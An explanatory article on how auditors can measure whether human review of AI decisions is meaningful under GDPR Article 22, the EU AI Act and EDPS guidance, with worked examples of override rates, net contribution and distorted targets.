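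Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

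The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by having someone approve every output. Laux notes that European data protection authorities anticipated this and stated in their guidance that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) considered a related question in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind that information. The company explained its methods in broad terms but would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

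The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the classification therefore depends on how lenders used the score.

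An overall agreement rate could easily hide such a fact. Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have low scores, and the bank refuses 195 of them. It also refuses 300 of the 800 applicants with good scores, perhaps because their incomes are too low. The bank's decisions match the scores in only 69.5% of cases, but a low score leads to refusal 97.5% of the time.

Even 97.5% doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, since loan officers might have rejected the same people after reading their bank statements. The score's role would be much clearer if the officers had recorded their decisions before seeing the scores and had refused only 60 of the 200. The court did not require this kind of evidence or set a percentage. It was also ruling on the company that produced the score, so the judgment doesn't settle how much a reviewer inside a single organisation has to do.

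Article 22 may change, but the existing version remains in force for now. A draft from EU member states appeared to drop a proposed restructuring of the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but negotiations couldn't start until the European Parliament had agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

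### Matching evidence to the legal tests

| Legal test | What it concerns | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can override or stop the AI (Article 14) | Authority | A trial override that changes the outcome, and a timed shutdown |
| People can obtain human intervention and contest a decision (Article 22) | Authority | Whether the person who handles an objection can change the decision, and how often they do |
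| Reviewers understand the AI and can interpret its output (Article 14) | A condition for useful influence | Performance on seeded errors |
| Reviewers stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Influence | How often they abandon a judgement they recorded before seeing the output |
| The decision is not based solely on automated processing (Article 22) | Influence | Prior judgements, and responses to seeded errors |
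| A score plays a determining role (SCHUFA) | Influence | How often a low score leads to refusal, and what lenders would have decided without it |
| Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks (Article 14) | Results | Catch rate, and net contribution weighted by harm |

An influence score can support a claim that reviewers affect decisions, but not that they improve them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions results mainly as an aim, and its detailed duties concern what reviewers are able to do. An organisation could probably meet most of those duties with reviewers who make decisions worse. Laux criticised the draft Act for demanding effective oversight without much guidance on how to achieve it. The final list of duties is similar, so much of that guidance has to come from standards that are still missing.

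### The Supervisor's definition

The EDPS sets a stricter standard. It defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Under these definitions, a conscientious reviewer whose net contribution is negative is not providing meaningful oversight. The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so an organisation that doesn't meet these definitions hasn't necessarily broken any rule.

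It also lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. The second column of the table suggests a way to check each one.

| Flawed assumption | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | Whether recent cases resemble the ones in its tests |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | What it does with deliberately unusual cases |
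| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Reviewers' judgements before and after they see the output |
| A decision isn't automated if a human supervises it | Whether reviewers' own information ever changes the decision |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | What happened to staff who disagreed with the system |
| Humans and machines work better together | Results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together |
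| Reviewers have adequate ways to override the system | A trial override on the real interface |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Catch rates with and without explanations |
| Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings | The system's error rate before review, and the catch rate |
| Reviewers know what to do | Their instructions, and their answers to practice cases |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Catch rates at normal workloads |
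| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Their targets, and patterns in their overrides |

Several of these assumptions can fail in the same system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who checked only whether the software allowed overrides would have missed these problems.

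Explanations can also mislead reviewers. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it made the decisions alone.

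### Which records to keep

| Record for each case | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The AI's output, with its confidence and version | To identify overrides and notice when an update changes the results |
| The reviewer's judgement before seeing the output | To distinguish agreement from deference |
| What the screen displayed | To find out whether the reviewer had any information that could expose a mistake |
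| Time taken | To identify reviews too short for anyone to have read the file |
| The final decision, with a short reason | To see what the reviewer changed, and in which direction |
| The later outcome | To find out whether the change was an improvement |

The software should lock the reviewer's first judgement before it reveals the AI's answer, because a reviewer who has seen the answer can copy it.

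The display record should include the layout as well as the documents. The EDPS warns that even the colours a system uses to present a decision can make people accept it hastily. An organisation that redesigns its screen should save the old version, or nobody will be able to tell what each reviewer saw.

Outcome data is usually the hardest to obtain, and successful appeals are a poor substitute. People who wrongly receive a benefit rarely appeal, so an auditor who relied on appeals would conclude that almost all mistakes were too harsh. Instead, a specialist can decide a sample of cases again without knowing what the AI or the reviewer decided.

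### Two departments with the same override rate

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor comments that this may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about how independently officers were judging. The 95% figure doesn't show whether officers' decisions in the other 5% of cases were better than the system's recommendations.

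Two invented council departments, housing and licensing, also override their AIs in 5% of cases. Each AI approves or refuses 1,000 applications and gets 900 right.

| | Housing | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Typical review time | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Cases where the reviewer first disagreed with the AI | 70 | 70 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Errors fixed | 40 | 15 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 10 | 35 |
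| Final decisions that were right | 930 | 880 |
| Net contribution | +30 | −20 |

The first three rows are identical. Both sets of reviewers spent the same time on each case and deferred to the AI in 20 of their 70 disagreements, so they had the same influence by most measures. They differ only in their outcomes, with housing's reviewers raising accuracy from 90% to 93% and licensing's lowering it to 88%. Chance could shift either net contribution by about 14 decisions, which isn't enough to reverse its sign.

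The auditor can find this out by having a specialist recheck only the 100 overrides, rather than all 2,000 cases. In the other 950 cases per department, the final decision is the AI's output, so those cases add nothing to the difference between the two. The auditor should mix in some accepted outputs so that the specialist can't tell which cases are overrides. Estimating the catch rates (40% in housing and 15% in licensing) would take a larger sample of accepted outputs, because most of the errors that reviewers missed are among them.

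The other records help explain the result. Suppose the display record shows that housing's reviewers could open the original documents, while licensing's saw only a summary written by the AI. In 28 of the 35 outputs that licensing's reviewers spoiled, the reviewer refused an application because the summary omitted a safety certificate that was in the file. Showing reviewers the certificate could prevent those 28 mistakes and turn a net loss of 20 into a net gain of 8.

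Without that change, licensing's reviews would be worth keeping only if an average fix prevented more than 2.3 times the harm caused by an average spoiled output.

### How measures become distorted

A measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to improve the number without improving the work. Suppose the council decides that housing's reviewers are too passive and sets them a target of overriding 10% of outputs. The reviewers have already rejected the 50 outputs that looked most suspicious, so the next 50 are less likely to be wrong. If only 10 of those are real errors, the reviewers now fix 50 errors in total and spoil 50 correct outputs. The override rate has doubled, but the net contribution has fallen from 30 to zero.

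Targets for speed cause the opposite problem. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A report of how many notices staff had reviewed would have made the scheme look well supervised.

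Reviewers can easily meet a minimum review time by leaving a file open while doing something else. Catch rates are harder to fake, but a department can still raise them by rejecting more outputs, so they mean little without the false rejection rate.

The choice of cases can distort even a good measure. Suppose a bank scores its reviewers only on 800 straightforward loan applications, because the outcomes of the other 200, which are complex, are slow and expensive to establish. On the straightforward applications, the reviewers fix 20 errors and spoil 5 correct outputs, a net gain of 15. On the complex ones, they fix 5 errors and spoil 25 correct outputs, a net loss of 20. The bank reports a benefit, although review has reduced the total number of correct decisions by 5.

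The EDPS recommends regular external audits. For organisations that review only a sample of cases, it also recommends more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This is sensible, but the auditor then has to weight the results. If she checks half of the risky cases and a twentieth of the rest, each risky case in her sample represents 2 cases and each ordinary one represents 20. An unweighted average would give the risky cases too much influence on the overall result. Someone outside the department should also choose the sample, since managers may prefer files that make their staff look good.

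### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In a 2022 survey of policies on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that requirements for human oversight can do harm. According to Laux's summary of the evidence behind this argument, people rely on algorithms too much in some situations and too little in others, and are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm's predictions are. Green concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight that policies assign to them.

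If so, the policies don't provide the protection they promise, and they may also help bad systems get adopted. An agency with a flawed algorithm can point to the human reviewer when critics object, and blame that reviewer when something goes wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's argument that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

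According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, assumed that doctors would catch its mistakes. But many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently, and some of its recommendations were unsafe.

Green's view of people's abilities is probably too sweeping. Laux notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on these biases, and in Dane County the judges needlessly imposed cash bail much less often than the algorithm would have. But the criticism of the policies holds even if some reviewers help, because an agency can satisfy a rule by appointing a reviewer without finding out whether that person helps. A regulator could close much of this loophole by requiring evidence of how accurate the AI is without human review and of the reviewers' net contribution. Laux similarly proposes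 that organisations justify using a system at all and publish the results of tests of its oversight.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. These are good first questions, but a reviewer may show no effect because there was nothing to correct, even if they were alert, so an auditor should run a seeded-error test before dismissing the claim.

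### Purposes other than accuracy

Some defenders of human review would reply that it has purposes besides correcting errors. Laux lists legitimacy, accountability, dignity and autonomy among them. A family that loses its housing benefit may reasonably want an official to hear its explanation and take responsibility for the decision, even if the AI was right. Accuracy figures don't capture this, because a correct decision made without a hearing still counts as a success.

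These purposes justify a review only if it achieves them. A doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds hasn't listened to the patient, and putting her name on it makes accountability worse if she had no real chance to decide otherwise. Having a human involved doesn't guarantee fairness either. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending who were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

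An auditor can check much of this directly. To assess contestability, she can lodge test objections and see whether they reach someone who has the case file and enough time and authority to change the decision. For accountability, she can ask who would have to explain a particular mistake and whether that person could have prevented it. Dignity is harder to measure, but she can ask people, including those whose objections failed, whether they understood the reasons for the decision and had a chance to respond.

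The right to contest a decision also depends on information. In the SCHUFA case, the German court worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't have the details, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to provide them. Even a sympathetic employee at the lender couldn't have told the applicant what to challenge.

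Reviewing every case may also be the wrong way to give applicants a hearing. If the licensing reviewers still lower accuracy after the council has fixed their screen, the council could let the AI decide routine applications and have the same staff hear objections in full. Applicants who object would then get more attention than they do in a four-minute check. The council would first need a legal basis for automated decisions under Article 22, and it would have to help people who are unlikely to complain, since they would lose the only human check they had. If it prefers to keep reviewing every case for accountability, it should measure the net contribution again with the new screen and tell the public how many fewer correct decisions it makes because of the reviews.
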